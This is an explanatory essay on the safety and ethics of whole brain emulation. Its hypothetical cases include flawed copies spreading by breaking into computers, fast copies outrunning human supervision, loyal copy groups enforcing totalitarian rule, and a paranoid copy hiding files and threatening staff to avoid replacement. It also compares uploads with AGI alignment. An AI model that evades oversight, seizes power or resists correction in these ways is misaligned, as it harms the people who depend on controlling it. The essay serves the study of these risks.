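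Copying a single original is safer than copying a hundred if a few dishonest copies could do irreparable harm, perhaps because they work in a laboratory that handles deadly viruses. A hundred originals are safer if the other copies can catch or outvote a small dishonest minority. Screening helps in both cases. If it reduced the chance that any one original is flawed to 0.11%, the chance of at least one flawed original among 100 would fall from 63% to about 11%.

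Having many originals gives much less protection if one of them is copied far more than the others. When original i accounts for a share wᵢ of the copies, the variance is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared shares. If one person accounts for half the copies and 99 others share the rest equally, that sum is about 0.25, the same as for four people copied equally. A company that reported having 100 originals could therefore give a misleading impression of its safety.

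### When copies fail together

Different originals may have correlated flaws. If the same screening test approved all of them, they may share whatever flaws it tends to miss. If the correlation between the flaws of any two originals is ρ, then k originals reduce the variance only as much as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred originals are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Adding more originals would give no protection against an error in the brain model that affects everyone's copies.

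Copies of one person have far more in common than strangers do, so they may be worse at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose a bank requires three officials to approve any large payment, and a certain fraud deceives one official in ten. If the officials are different people who judge independently, the fraud will deceive all three only once in a thousand attempts. If they are three copies of one person, the risk depends on why some officials fall for the fraud. If everyone has a 10% chance of a momentary lapse, copies that work separately can still catch each other's mistakes, because random noise or small differences in their surroundings will cause them to lapse at different times. But if one official in ten has a permanent blind spot for this kind of fraud, either all three copies will have it or none will. The fraud then has a 10% chance of success, the same as if only one official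 had to approve the payment.

Emotional breakdowns could coincide for similar reasons. If the woman with the bad temper had a thousand copies and they all learned on the same morning that she had died, many might become depressed in the same month. Some would probably cope better than others, through chance or because they had friends nearby. The longer two copies have lived apart, the less likely they are to react alike, although they could still share a blind spot or an old fear after decades.

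A physical attack could also affect many copies at once. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American opinion essay about Hanson's book, points out that if all emulations lived in a few huge cities, a few large bombs could destroy every one of them.

But similarity also helps the people responsible for safety. If auditors catch one copy of an official selling favours, they know to investigate all the others. They would learn much less about a corrupt human's colleagues from catching him. Likewise, after one copy of the woman became depressed, the laboratory could look for the same early signs in the rest.

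### Speed, numbers and power

A failing that causes limited trouble in one person could cause enormous trouble in many fast copies. For example, an official might take a bribe about once every ten years of work. A million copies of him running at 1,000 times human speed would together experience a billion subjective years in one calendar year. If opportunities arose as often per subjective year as before, the copies would take about a hundred million bribes in that time.

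Speed also makes it harder for humans to intervene. Suppose the woman's copy loses its temper for half an hour of its own time. At 1,000 times human speed, the outburst lasts less than two seconds, and any angry message the copy sends will go out before a supervisor notices. If a human investigator then spends a day reading the messages, the copy has almost three years to prepare excuses. Fast copies of other people could supervise it more easily, provided they didn't share its failings.

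How much harm a copy can do depends mainly on what it controls. A vain copy would do little harm sorting invoices, but if it commanded an army, it could refuse to admit a mistake until thousands of people had died. Many human leaders have been vain, but they had to work through subordinates who could argue, delay or resign. Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations, because a ruler could run faster than other people and put short-lived copies of himself in positions of trust.

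Favouritism could also become a much bigger problem. Hanson expects members of a clan to trust one another more than relatives or identical twins do today, and he thinks emulations would need strong policies against nepotism. An auditor investigating a copy of itself might find the copy's excuses convincing because it would have made the same ones.

The Scientific American essay argues that Hanson is too optimistic about what would happen to biological people. In his scenario, some of them live on investment income, but according to the essay, clever emulations would find a way to take that income. Humans would then die out unless the emulations chose to support them. This wouldn't require a psychopath, since ordinary greed might be enough when combined with the human ability to find reasons why other people don't deserve their money.

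But copies would inherit the originals' consciences along with their greed, and at first many would have living children and friends. These restraints would be least reliable where copies of one person held all the important posts, because if one copy's conscience allowed a scheme, the others' probably would too.

### Groups of copies that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group. A group could save a worker's state when the worker was most productive, then start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy when the task was finished. Shulman thinks this could make emulations several times as productive at such tasks.

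Most people would presumably object to being the copy that ends. Some might regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening, and others might accept it for a cause, as a soldier does. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. If competition pushed wages down to roughly the cost of running an emulation, groups of workers who accepted being ended could outbid everyone else for computers.

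A government could use the same method to produce reliably loyal copies. It would test a saved state thoroughly, run copies of it for a short time, and replace them before their opinions changed. Shulman imagines billions of these copies working as soldiers, police and officials, perhaps with one watching each resident. He says they could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or defend a liberal constitution, but could also maintain a totalitarian state forever.

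Frequently replacing copies with fresh ones would protect the group from drift and from risks that build up over a long life. But if the original was cruel or paranoid, his copies would never mellow with age or learn from a colleague. Dictators have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. Soldiers who were all copies of one man would be much more likely to all make the same choice.

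A group of copies could be dangerous even if every member were sane. Shulman describes two powers, each able to destroy the other by attacking first, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who value their own lives would find that terrible. But members of a self-sacrificing group, who accept deletion every day and can expect new copies to replace them after the victory, might consider the losses tolerable.

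Competition could also produce mentally ill copies, even if the original person was healthy and carefully chosen. A group could test artificial equivalents of drugs or brain surgery on thousands of copies, keep the most productive, and delete the others. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. He also warns that if a change increased both output and the risk of insanity, groups that refused to adopt it might not survive.

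In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that these groups would probably stay much smaller than Shulman suggests. People with identical values can still coordinate badly, and in both nature and business, shared values work best on a small scale. Copies that specialise in different jobs learn different things, and merging what they have learned into one mind may not be easy. A group that keeps returning to a single saved state would therefore innovate less. Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same benefits cheaply, since copies could agree to the terms of their lives before starting them.

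These objections are persuasive for companies, which have to keep improving to survive, but weaker for a secret police force, because a dictator may accept uninventive officers as long as they are loyal. Even Hanson agrees that copies of one highly trained worker could share values and cooperate somewhat more easily.

A reader commenting on Hanson's post raises a different difficulty. If every copy cares only about itself, sharing that value doesn't help the copies work together. A million copies of a psychopath might all want money, but each would want it for itself, so they might betray one another as readily as they would anyone else. Shulman describes a way around this. A selfish man who cares equally about two future copies of himself has a reason to make them care about each other before they start to compete. If he succeeded, the copies would be loyal to each other but callous towards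 everyone else, which is more dangerous than selfishness alone.

Shulman recommends selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, so that benevolent ones have the early advantage. He also describes a peaceful use for copy groups. Two countries that distrust each other could inspect each other's territory with teams of copies from both sides. The inspectors could send only short public messages, and regularly returning them to a saved state would erase any secrets they had learned.

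### Stolen minds and stolen computers

Choosing carefully whom to copy achieves little if someone can steal a copy or the computers to run it on. According to Hanson, a thief could enslave the copy, extract its secrets, or use its training without paying for it. A stolen copy of an honest engineer might refuse to help, but the thief could run it in a simulated environment that made it believe it was still working for its employer. This could work even if the copy's only flaw was a willingness to trust what it saw.

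Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tie the overall danger of emulation to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe to them if computer owners can keep control of their processing time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if thieves can easily take it.

Theft also means that the laboratory no longer decides how many copies each original has. Suppose one copy in a million wants more copies of itself and can break into other people's computers to run them. If the number of these copies doubled every week, one would become about a million in 20 weeks. A flaw that makes a copy spread could therefore become common even if it was extremely rare among the originals.

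Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Computers have become much faster since 2014 and human emulation is still far off, so by this argument some of that advantage is already lost. Less confidently, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more emulations at the start. If these came from many different people, no single person's flaws would dominate, but engineers would know less about how to find faults in any of them.

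Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on security. If the computers that run emulations can be secured, they think open research would reduce the danger. It would presumably let more people check the models for errors and make it harder for one company to choose everyone who is copied. If computers are hopelessly insecure, openness may increase the danger, because anyone who broke into enough of them would already have the software to run there. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open methods and free software. A laboratory could follow that advice and still keep every person's scan secret, since other researchers can check how a model neuron works without a copy of anyone's mind.

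## May a flawed copy be repaired, paused or deleted?

No screening test is perfect, and a healthy copy can fall ill later, so a laboratory that runs enough copies will eventually have one that is miserable or dangerous. The laboratory could treat that copy much as a doctor treats a person. Unlike a doctor, it could also return the copy to last month's state, rewrite part of its brain, or try a cure on a duplicate first. Most of these methods would work just as well on a copy that the laboratory merely found inconvenient.

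### Therapy and simulated drugs

Talking therapy requires the least knowledge of the brain. The therapist has to understand the copy only as well as any other patient, and the copy keeps all its memories. But therapy works only if the model can learn properly. If rounding erases small changes to its synapses, a copy might agree with its therapist every week for a year without feeling better. A copy running much faster than a human would have to slow down for its sessions or see a therapist who was also an emulation.

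Engineers would give a copy a drug by making the model's receptors behave as they would under the drug. They must know which receptors the drug acts on, and the model must include those receptors and the slow adjustments that follow. An antidepressant would have nothing to act on in a copy built from a wiring diagram alone. In a copy that includes the chemistry, engineers can apply a simulated drug to a single region and remove it instantly, with no risk to the liver, though the copy could still go through withdrawal.

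Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes Sandberg's idea of virtual painkillers that leave out the signals corresponding to pain. These might help a copy with back pain, but probably not one that was grieving or paranoid. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think that disabling an emulation's pain centre altogether would probably impair its ability to function.

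### Going back to a saved state

Restoring a saved state requires no understanding of the brain, but it erases everything the copy has learned since the save, so the copy would forget conversations that its friends remember. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths", as when one is destroyed and restored without its memories since the last backup. Such a loss would be close to dying if it covered thirty years, but would hardly matter if it covered an hour.

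The restored copy is as prone to the illness as before, and an exact replay would lead to the same breakdown. To avoid this, the staff must change its work, its company or at least the random noise. A new run may avoid the illness if it was bad luck, but if a modelling error is slowly distorting how the copy learns, the illness will probably return after about the same time. A laboratory that restored the copy every few months might never notice the error.

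### Why a trait has no single switch

Treating Parkinson's disease shows how hard it is to change only one thing in a brain. The disease kills neurons that supply dopamine to a pathway involved in movement, and drugs called dopamine agonists imitate the missing dopamine. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) explains that drugs that replace dopamine also act on the reward pathway, which is involved in addiction. Some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

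*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) examined 470 patients in Luxembourg. Of the 253 who took agonists, 15.4% screened positive for an impulse-control disorder, compared with 6.9% of the 217 who did not. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they gave the disorder to about one in twelve of the patients who took them. The researchers didn't assign the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the disorders also became more common among agonist users over two years. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, also found that the risk rose with the dose.

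Most patients on agonists had no such disorder. In the Spanish study, those who did were more likely to have had impulse problems before or to have already been impulsive. The same chemical change therefore seems to affect different brains differently, and a simulated drug that was safe for one person's copy might cause a gambling problem in another's.

Unlike doctors, engineers could apply the agonist only in the movement pathway, because researchers know roughly which pathway does what. But nobody has a comparable map for paranoia or callousness.

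A very simple model shows why even a good map might not be enough. Suppose that a copy's callousness is C = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ, where each w is the strength of a synapse and each a is how much that synapse contributes. Suppose that its calmness in a crisis is S = b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + bₙwₙ. The smallest edit that lowers C by one unit changes each synapse in proportion to its a, and it lowers S by

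(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ)/(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²).

If this comes to 0.3, every unit of callousness the engineers remove also removes 0.3 units of the copy's calmness. They could choose a larger edit that leaves calmness unchanged, but only if they knew all the b's. They would need the same information about patience, humour and every other trait they wanted to keep. A real brain is harder to edit, because the effect of changing one synapse depends on the state of the others.

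### Editing the model

Bradley and Saad compare the problem to changing how a language model behaves in one narrow area. They cite a 2025 finding that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. An edit meant to cure the woman's temper could likewise leave her copy unable to object when someone cheats it. Her friends might notice the copy's improved temper before anyone realized it had become easy to exploit.

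In the simple model, reversing the sign of the edit makes the copy more callous by the same amount. Engineers who found their edits by automatic search could make a copy more callous by setting the software to maximise the score it had been minimising. So a laboratory can't develop a reliable cure for callousness without also learning how to cause it, and a thief or a government could use the same software.

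Even well-meaning engineers would have to decide what needs curing. Koene (2006), in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics*, points out that choosing which functions we consider "desirable or healthy" for an emulation raises an ethical issue. For example, a company might sincerely believe that a copy refuses to work at weekends because it has a disorder.

### Trying the cure on a branch first

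A laboratory could pause the ill copy, start a branch from its current state, and give the treatment to the branch. If the branch recovers and stays well, the staff would give the paused copy the same treatment. The ill copy risks very little, and the staff don't need to know why the treatment works.

One branch would not be enough, because it might recover by chance. Suppose the staff try ten edits, each on 100 branches, and run every branch for six subjective months. At 1,000 times human speed this takes less than four and a half hours, but the branches live through 500 subjective years in total. If each useless edit has a 5% chance of looking effective, and all ten are useless, the chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The staff would therefore have to retest the apparent winner on new branches.

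The test moves the risk to the branches, each of which is as much a copy of the woman as the paused one. When the test ends, there are a thousand of them, and some may be in a worse state than when they started. If the staff delete them all, they will have ended a thousand patients to cure one.

### What the laboratory owes the copy

How much that matters depends on whether a copy has a mind that can be wronged. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. According to BioEdge, he thinks we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original, and treat it accordingly. The principle is a guide for acting while nobody knows whether emulations are conscious, and evidence can override it. Sandberg told Ars Technica that internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's would be one example of such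 evidence. He also suggested that an emulation having the equivalent of an epileptic seizure is probably not conscious, though he found that case more worrying.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, which is a reason to accept something like this principle. If they are right, being made of software would not in itself lower the moral status of a copy with the woman's psychology.

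Sandberg worries about incurable emulations because he thinks an emulation should be treated like its original. On this view, if it would be wrong to switch off life support for a person in a certain condition, it is wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition, even if running it is expensive and teaches researchers nothing. He told Live Science that it is uncertain whether researchers could instead store such copies and try to make better versions.

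Storing a paused copy would be cheap. Its saved state, about 100 terabytes, would fit on a few hard disks, and nearly all the expense comes from running the copy. A stored copy also feels nothing. But a permanent pause takes away the rest of the copy's life as completely as deletion does, so storage is better than deletion only if there is a real chance that someone will find a treatment and restart the copy.

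The philosopher Thomas Metzinger objects to creating such minds at all. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he imagines scientists asking for money to engineer infants with cognitive and emotional deficits to study their development. Any ethics committee would refuse. He thinks the first conscious machines could be like those infants, with many deficits that they would experience and nobody to represent them on the committee.

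His objection is strong against a laboratory that expects its first hundred emulations to be damaged and plans to learn from them. It applies equally to branches made to test a risky edit. It is weaker against a laboratory with good reason to expect a healthy copy, since parents also risk having a child who will be ill. Researchers may not notice when they move from one case to the other. Bradley and Saad mention a team that simulated brain networks in Parkinson's disease on a supercomputer and remarked that virtual experiments, unlike those on patients, have no limitations. That was presumably true of their simulation but would not be true of an emulated patient.

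### Who controls the controls?

Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that emulations are extremely vulnerable because the person who can cure a copy can also hurt it. On the definition he adopts, B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. B is less vulnerable if several independent people can supply what it needs, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse.

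Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's mood, intelligence and personality by remote control, or kill the child instantly. Accepting is permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world always acts justly, but not if everyone there is cruel. Chomanski concludes that whether we may create emulations depends mainly on whether our institutions can stop people from abusing such power.

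He doubts that a single official protector would be enough, because the protector would be human too. Money and politics could corrupt a licensing system, and he cites studies in which investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. He prefers competition, in which emulations could earn money, pay an agency to protect them, and switch agencies if they were treated badly. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes.

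Competition among agencies would work best for healthy copies with valuable skills. A copy too depressed to work can't pay its agency, and a paranoid one may distrust every agency. Chomanski admits that the scheme would probably fail for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Such lawsuits might also suit a severely ill copy better. Changing agencies would also be hard, because the old agency would have to send the copy's file to the new one and then delete the original, and a dishonest agency could keep a duplicate running.

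### When making a copy safe means wronging it

Bradley and Saad argue that making such a mind safe would tend to wrong it. In their story, a company builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts out incoherent, so the company adjusts her until she can think. It then tests her by making her believe she has escaped and can harm people. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory, changes her parameters and tests her again. This stage alone lasts about ten million subjective years before the first customers can hire her.

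They list ten wrongs that Emma plausibly suffers: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Several are hard to avoid without making the tests useless. For example, if the company told Emma that her escape was staged, it would no longer learn what she would do after a real one.

Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't justify deleting dangerous versions of Emma as self-defence, because it deletes many while they are too confused to threaten anyone, and because it knowingly created the danger. Keeping backups doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces wrongful destruction only by adding to wrongful creation, and somebody must still decide when to make a backup and how long to keep it.

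Giving Emma a pleasant life afterwards is not enough either. A person who steals $1,000 from a colleague has still wronged her, even if he once helped her get a large pay rise. Many of the early Emmas would also no longer exist to enjoy the compensation.

Doubt about whether Emma is conscious doesn't remove the problem. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that she has moral interests comparable to a human's. Even at 1%, ten million subjective years of testing amount to an expected 100,000 years of testing on someone with such interests.

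A faithful copy of one person should need less of this treatment than Emma. It would start out coherent, with the woman's values and conscience, so the laboratory would not have to build a character by trial and error. But the staff would still want to deceive it in tests, watch its thoughts and restrict its access to the outside world. The case for wronging it is also weaker, because her record is already some evidence of how it will behave.

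Bradley and Saad don't claim that safety and decent treatment are incompatible. They tentatively suggest legal protection for such minds, and a tax that rises with stronger signs that a system has moral interests and with worse treatment by its owner. This tax would make a thousand test branches expensive, which might encourage laboratories to try therapy first.

### A copy that becomes paranoid

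Suppose the woman's copy works at human speed for a laboratory that saves its state every month. After a year, it tells colleagues that the staff read its thoughts and plan to replace it with a more obedient version. It has started hiding files and has threatened a technician.

Some of what the copy fears may be true. The staff probably do monitor its neural activity, and restoring an earlier save would replace it with a version that trusted them. So they should start by telling the copy exactly what they monitor and what they are considering, and see whether its fears change. Meanwhile, they can cut off its access to anything it could damage. If that is not enough, they can pause it, which isn't possible with a violent human patient.

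| Response | Consent | The copy's interests | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy and simulated drugs | The copy can refuse; overriding it requires showing that it can no longer decide for itself | It keeps its memories but may suffer until the treatment works | Continues unless the staff limit its access |
| Return to an earlier save | The paranoid copy would almost certainly refuse | The illness ends at once; some memories go; the propensity stays | Ends for now, but may return |
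| Pause | It may object beforehand | It feels nothing, but other people's lives go on without it | Ends while the pause lasts, unless someone steals the file |
| Deletion | A request made while it is paranoid would be unreliable | It loses any chance of recovery | Ends, unless other copies have the same fault |

Danger to others rarely justifies deletion. Bradley and Saad accept that destroying someone may be permissible when it is the only means of self-defence. Deleting a copy that staff can pause doesn't meet that condition, because pausing it removes the same danger and still allows for a later cure. The exception would be if the laboratory couldn't stop thieves from taking the file and running it.

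Choosing between treatment and an earlier save is harder. The staff could find out when the paranoia began by restarting old saves and interviewing them. If each interview halves the range, four are enough to find the right month among twelve, but each one creates a branch that someone must keep or end. If the copy was last well in month eight, it would lose four months by going back, and every month of unsuccessful treatment would add another month to the loss.

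Treatment should probably still come first. It may preserve the whole year, and the old saves will remain if it fails. Many countries let doctors treat dangerous patients against their will when illness has left them unable to decide, and a similar rule could cover simulated drugs. Erasing four months against the copy's will needs a much stronger justification, such as severe suffering that no treatment relieves. The staff could also store the paranoid state before restoring an older one, in case someone later finds a cure, but they would then be responsible for two copies.

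### Does the original's consent bind the copy?

The woman might have signed a document before the scan saying that the laboratory may delete any copy of her that becomes psychotic. The copy would remember signing it. If the copy is the same person as the woman, the document resembles the instructions that some psychiatric patients write about their treatment during a future episode. If the copy is someone new, she had no more right to agree to its deletion than a mother has to agree to her daughter's death.

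Sandberg raised the legal version of this problem with Live Science, asking whether a contract applies to both copies if one party is copied. Chomanski says that if identity survives emulation, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives in advance. But a contract that protects the copy is easy to honour even if the copy is not the person who signed it, because the copy benefits. A contract to delete the copy is acceptable only if the copy is the person who signed it, which is disputed. If it is someone else, the laboratory has killed a person who never agreed.

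Even the same person can change her mind. She signed without knowing what life as a copy would be like, and after a year the copy knows much more about it. Bradley and Saad similarly point out that Emma's agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee her agreement later, because her mind changes so much in between. They add that consent means little if the company has shaped the mind that gives it.

The woman's document is still useful as evidence of what her copy would want, especially in the first weeks. While the copy is well, the laboratory could ask it to confirm or rewrite the document with an independent adviser present, and ask again every few months. If the copy later became paranoid, the staff would have its own instructions about drugs and earlier saves. They would have good reason to follow these even if the copy objected, provided its illness had clearly taken away its ability to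 decide. An instruction to delete the copy should carry less weight, because the staff could still delete it later if they waited, but couldn't undo a mistaken deletion.

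## Are copies of humans safer than artificial intelligence built from scratch?

A copy that isn't perfectly safe may still be worth making if it is safer than what people would otherwise build. Many researchers expect that alternative to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work at least as well as people can. Developers don't yet know how to make sure that an AGI would be aligned, meaning that its aims are good for the people it affects. Some writers on AI safety hope that copied people could do the same work with human motives, while others think copies would be more dangerous than AGI.

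### Why human motives might help

An AI built from scratch could in principle pursue almost any aim. The usual example is a machine that cares only about making paperclips and treats people as raw material. A faithful copy of the woman with the bad temper would love her sister and want much of what other people want. Byrnes (2023) says in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that with an emulation "we kinda know what we're getting".

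Familiar motives may also be easier to monitor. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, notes in its profile of whole brain emulation that people have a huge amount of experience understanding human intelligence. Nobody has that kind of experience with a new AI. The woman's friends can often tell when she is hiding something, and they might be able to tell with her copy too.

Some advocates of emulation also use the example of a copy to argue that a less capable mind could safely rely on a more capable one. Suppose a laboratory copies a kind man and runs the copy faster than he can think. The copy would remember his children and want them to be safe. It would probably wish him well too, unless he forced it to work without reward. The advocates admit that torture could turn almost any copy against its original, and that the aims of copy and original could diverge over the years. Even if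 the argument succeeds for the man and his copy, it gives much less reason to expect the copy to treat strangers well.

### The plan to copy trusted people

In the most common version of the plan, a laboratory would scan a few widely trusted people and run copies of them while AGI is being developed. The copies could research alignment and check the decisions of AI systems, which would be slow and expensive for biological people to do. They could also do enough of the economy's work to make it easier for governments to ban AGI. A society with many copies would need to protect them from theft and abuse, and the same security could help contain a hostile AI.

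The plan requires copies to be fast and cheap, and they may be neither. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, estimates that one copy would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors, cost around $40,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times human speed. At top speed, the amount of work a human does in an hour would cost about $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. One per cent of the AI computing power that the memo projects for 2027 would run about 50 copies.

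These figures assume a detailed model of the brain on present hardware, so they could fall. Until then, they weaken some of the fears about copies as well as the hopes. One copy of a dishonest official, running at five times human speed on 20,000 processors, would be much easier to supervise than a million copies running at Hanson's 1,000 times human speed. But if AI can do most jobs for a tiny fraction of the price, employers will use copies only where they need a particular person.

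### Having human desires and being aligned

Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, objects that a copy with ordinary human desires could still be terrible for other people, since Stalin had human desires too. Dearnaley thinks a truly aligned agent would want only what was best for the people it served, and would value its own survival only as a way to go on helping them. Even very good parents aren't that selfless, so by this standard no human copy would be aligned.

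The standard may be higher than safety requires. A doctor who wants a good salary and a long holiday can still be safe to trust with a patient. Dearnaley worries mainly about what people do when they have far more power than everyone around them. He estimates that a few per cent of people have no working conscience, which roughly matches surveys of psychopathy. Screening would exclude some of them, but he expects power to corrupt many of the others, and thinks even a very moral person could become a meddling autocrat.

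His evidence is that hardly any autocrats have served their citizens well. He concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample, since people who fight their way to absolute power are probably more ruthless than average. A laboratory could avoid that bias by choosing people who never wanted power, but it would then know very little about how they would behave with it.

Copies would also threaten one another. In Dearnaley's example, a decent person uploads early and raises her IQ to 1,000, but is helpless against someone with Stalin's morals who reaches 10,000. Dearnaley doubts that a dictator inside a computer would be content with a virtual palace, because dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, and by the time they have what they want, they have too many enemies to step down safely.

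Defenders of the plan reply that the first group should include more than ten people, and that later groups might include everyone. If a few were cruel, the rest could band together and enforce rules, as people do now. That would work while the copies were roughly equal, but not if one could improve itself much faster than the others could organise.

One reader suggested to Dearnaley that a laboratory with full access to an emulated brain could edit the copy until it was better aligned than an unfamiliar AI. The reader admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a human mind. Dearnaley thinks that making a human copy selfless is technically harder than building a selfless AI, and that somebody would also have to persuade every copy to accept the change. He concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI. Before anyone let copies enhance themselves, he would want an aligned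 AI at least twice as clever as the cleverest copy to enforce the law.

### How much decency depends on other people

Both sides agree that most people usually behave tolerably well. They disagree about how much of that would survive if nobody could object.

A simple model shows why a good record may not answer this. Suppose an official abuses an opportunity when its value to him, g, is greater than

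c + pL,

where c is how bad he would feel about it, p is the chance of punishment, and L is what the punishment would cost him. Take two officials who both face a p of 0.5 and an L of 10. For the first, c is 3, so only a bribe worth more than 8 would tempt him. For the second, c is 30, so the bribe would have to be worth more than 35. If nobody has ever offered either of them more than 7, both have spotless records.

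Now suppose a laboratory copies them both and gives the copies so much power that nobody can punish them. With p at zero, the first copy will take any bribe worth more than 3, while the second will still refuse anything up to 30. The laboratory couldn't have used their records to tell the two apart. In real people, c may change too, since it is easier to feel justified when nobody complains.

A better test would be someone who has already had great power and little supervision. George Washington gave up the presidency after two terms, when he could probably have kept it, but he also held more than a hundred people in slavery. He showed much less restraint towards people who could not resist him than towards citizens who could, and almost nobody could resist a powerful enough copy.

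Replying to a reader, Dearnaley argues that societies have become more equal partly because technology makes sabotage more damaging, so no advanced society can safely have a large group of angry people. The reader answers that people could easily switch off troublesome copies or copy them less often. This seems right, so copies on someone else's computer would lack a protection that oppressed people have sometimes had. Biological people could lose the same protection if powerful copies stopped needing them.

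At first, a copy would depend on people for electricity, repairs and company. It could still have human friends if it ran at five times human speed. Under those conditions, a copy of a decent person would keep many of its original's restraints, and would probably be safer than a powerful AI with unknown aims. It would be less safe than a truly aligned AI, if anyone could build one, because such an AI would stay honest even when nobody could punish it.

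### Kind people who reason badly

Wei Dai, a programmer who has long written about AI safety, worries that a well-meaning copy with the resources of a whole galaxy could do something terrible because of a mistaken idea about what is good. For example, someone who sincerely believed that sinners deserve eternal punishment might decide to inflict it.

People's values include emotions, habits and intuitions that contradict one another, so they don't determine what someone should do with a galaxy. Dai thinks there may be a correct way to turn them into consistent aims. If there is, some people may lack the ability or interest to find it, and a perfect copy of them would too. This flaw is harder to screen for than callousness because the person has no disorder and nothing to hide, and the screeners may share it.

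A laboratory could choose people who are good at philosophy, but Dai points out that they would be unrepresentative. Philosophers are more likely than other people to be atheists, for instance, so religious people might reasonably object to putting them in charge. Dai would prefer to pause AI for decades while researchers work on these problems.

Advocates of copying reply that the immediate aim is to stop AI from killing everyone. Once that danger had passed, the copies would have plenty of time to think about values, and everyone would benefit if even a few of them succeeded. Wasting a tenth of what humanity could achieve would be a small loss compared with extinction. The reply is persuasive if the first copies leave later generations free to correct them. But 80,000 Hours warns that digital people wouldn't age or die, so their initial values could last a very long time.

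### What an imperfect copy might lose

Both sides have so far assumed that the copy is accurate. A perfect copy would be as safe as the original person would be in its position, but an imperfect one might lack the traits that made that person trustworthy.

According to the 2026 memo, intelligence may survive copying errors better than character does. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas common drugs and small genetic differences change how people learn, feel and remember. If engineers get the slow changes in synapses slightly wrong, the copy may be recognisably the same person with a different personality, or could even be, in the memo's words, "effectively drunk or insane". Patients who became antisocial after a brain lesion are further evidence that character can change without intelligence changing.

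Copying errors matter especially when the original is exceptionally trustworthy. Suppose trustworthiness follows a bell curve and the correlation between originals and their copies is 0.5. A laboratory chooses someone three standard deviations above the mean, a level about one person in 740 reaches. Her copies would average only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4% of them would be less trustworthy than the average person. These figures assume that copying errors leave the copies within the normal human range. If engineers use machine learning to fill gaps in the scan, the copy could gradually drift outside that range.

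The memo also questions whether a human copy would be easier to trust than an AI, because developers can see a language model's internal states and will have spent far more effort designing and testing it. The claim that people understand human minds better is about a different kind of understanding. A woman's friends can interpret what she says without knowing anything about her neurons. If she were emulated, engineers could read every number in the emulation, as they can in a language model, but they would have had much less practice working out what the numbers mean. If the copy had changed slightly, familiarity could even mislead her friends, because they would keep interpreting it as if it were her.

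Advocates sometimes propose making a trusted copy more intelligent step by step, until it can compete with the most advanced AI. According to one memo, this would change the copy far more than any drug could. A small dose of the wrong chemical can alter someone's personality, so the copy's conscience might not survive a tenfold increase in intelligence.

### Partial emulations could arrive first

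Some of the strongest opposition to emulation research comes from *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which objects to what researchers would make on the way to an emulated human. It describes the emulated human itself as an "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense", and considers the risks of making one probably well worth taking.

Before researchers could emulate a whole person, they would be able to make partial emulations, software that reproduces some working parts of a brain. These might include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or a piece of cortex that learns as ours does. AI companies could take those parts, enlarge them and train them for other purposes. The result might learn as well as a person but have no conscience. Because copying some of the brain's abilities is easier than copying all of them, the essay predicts that a typical project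 will stop partway, having done harm but no good.

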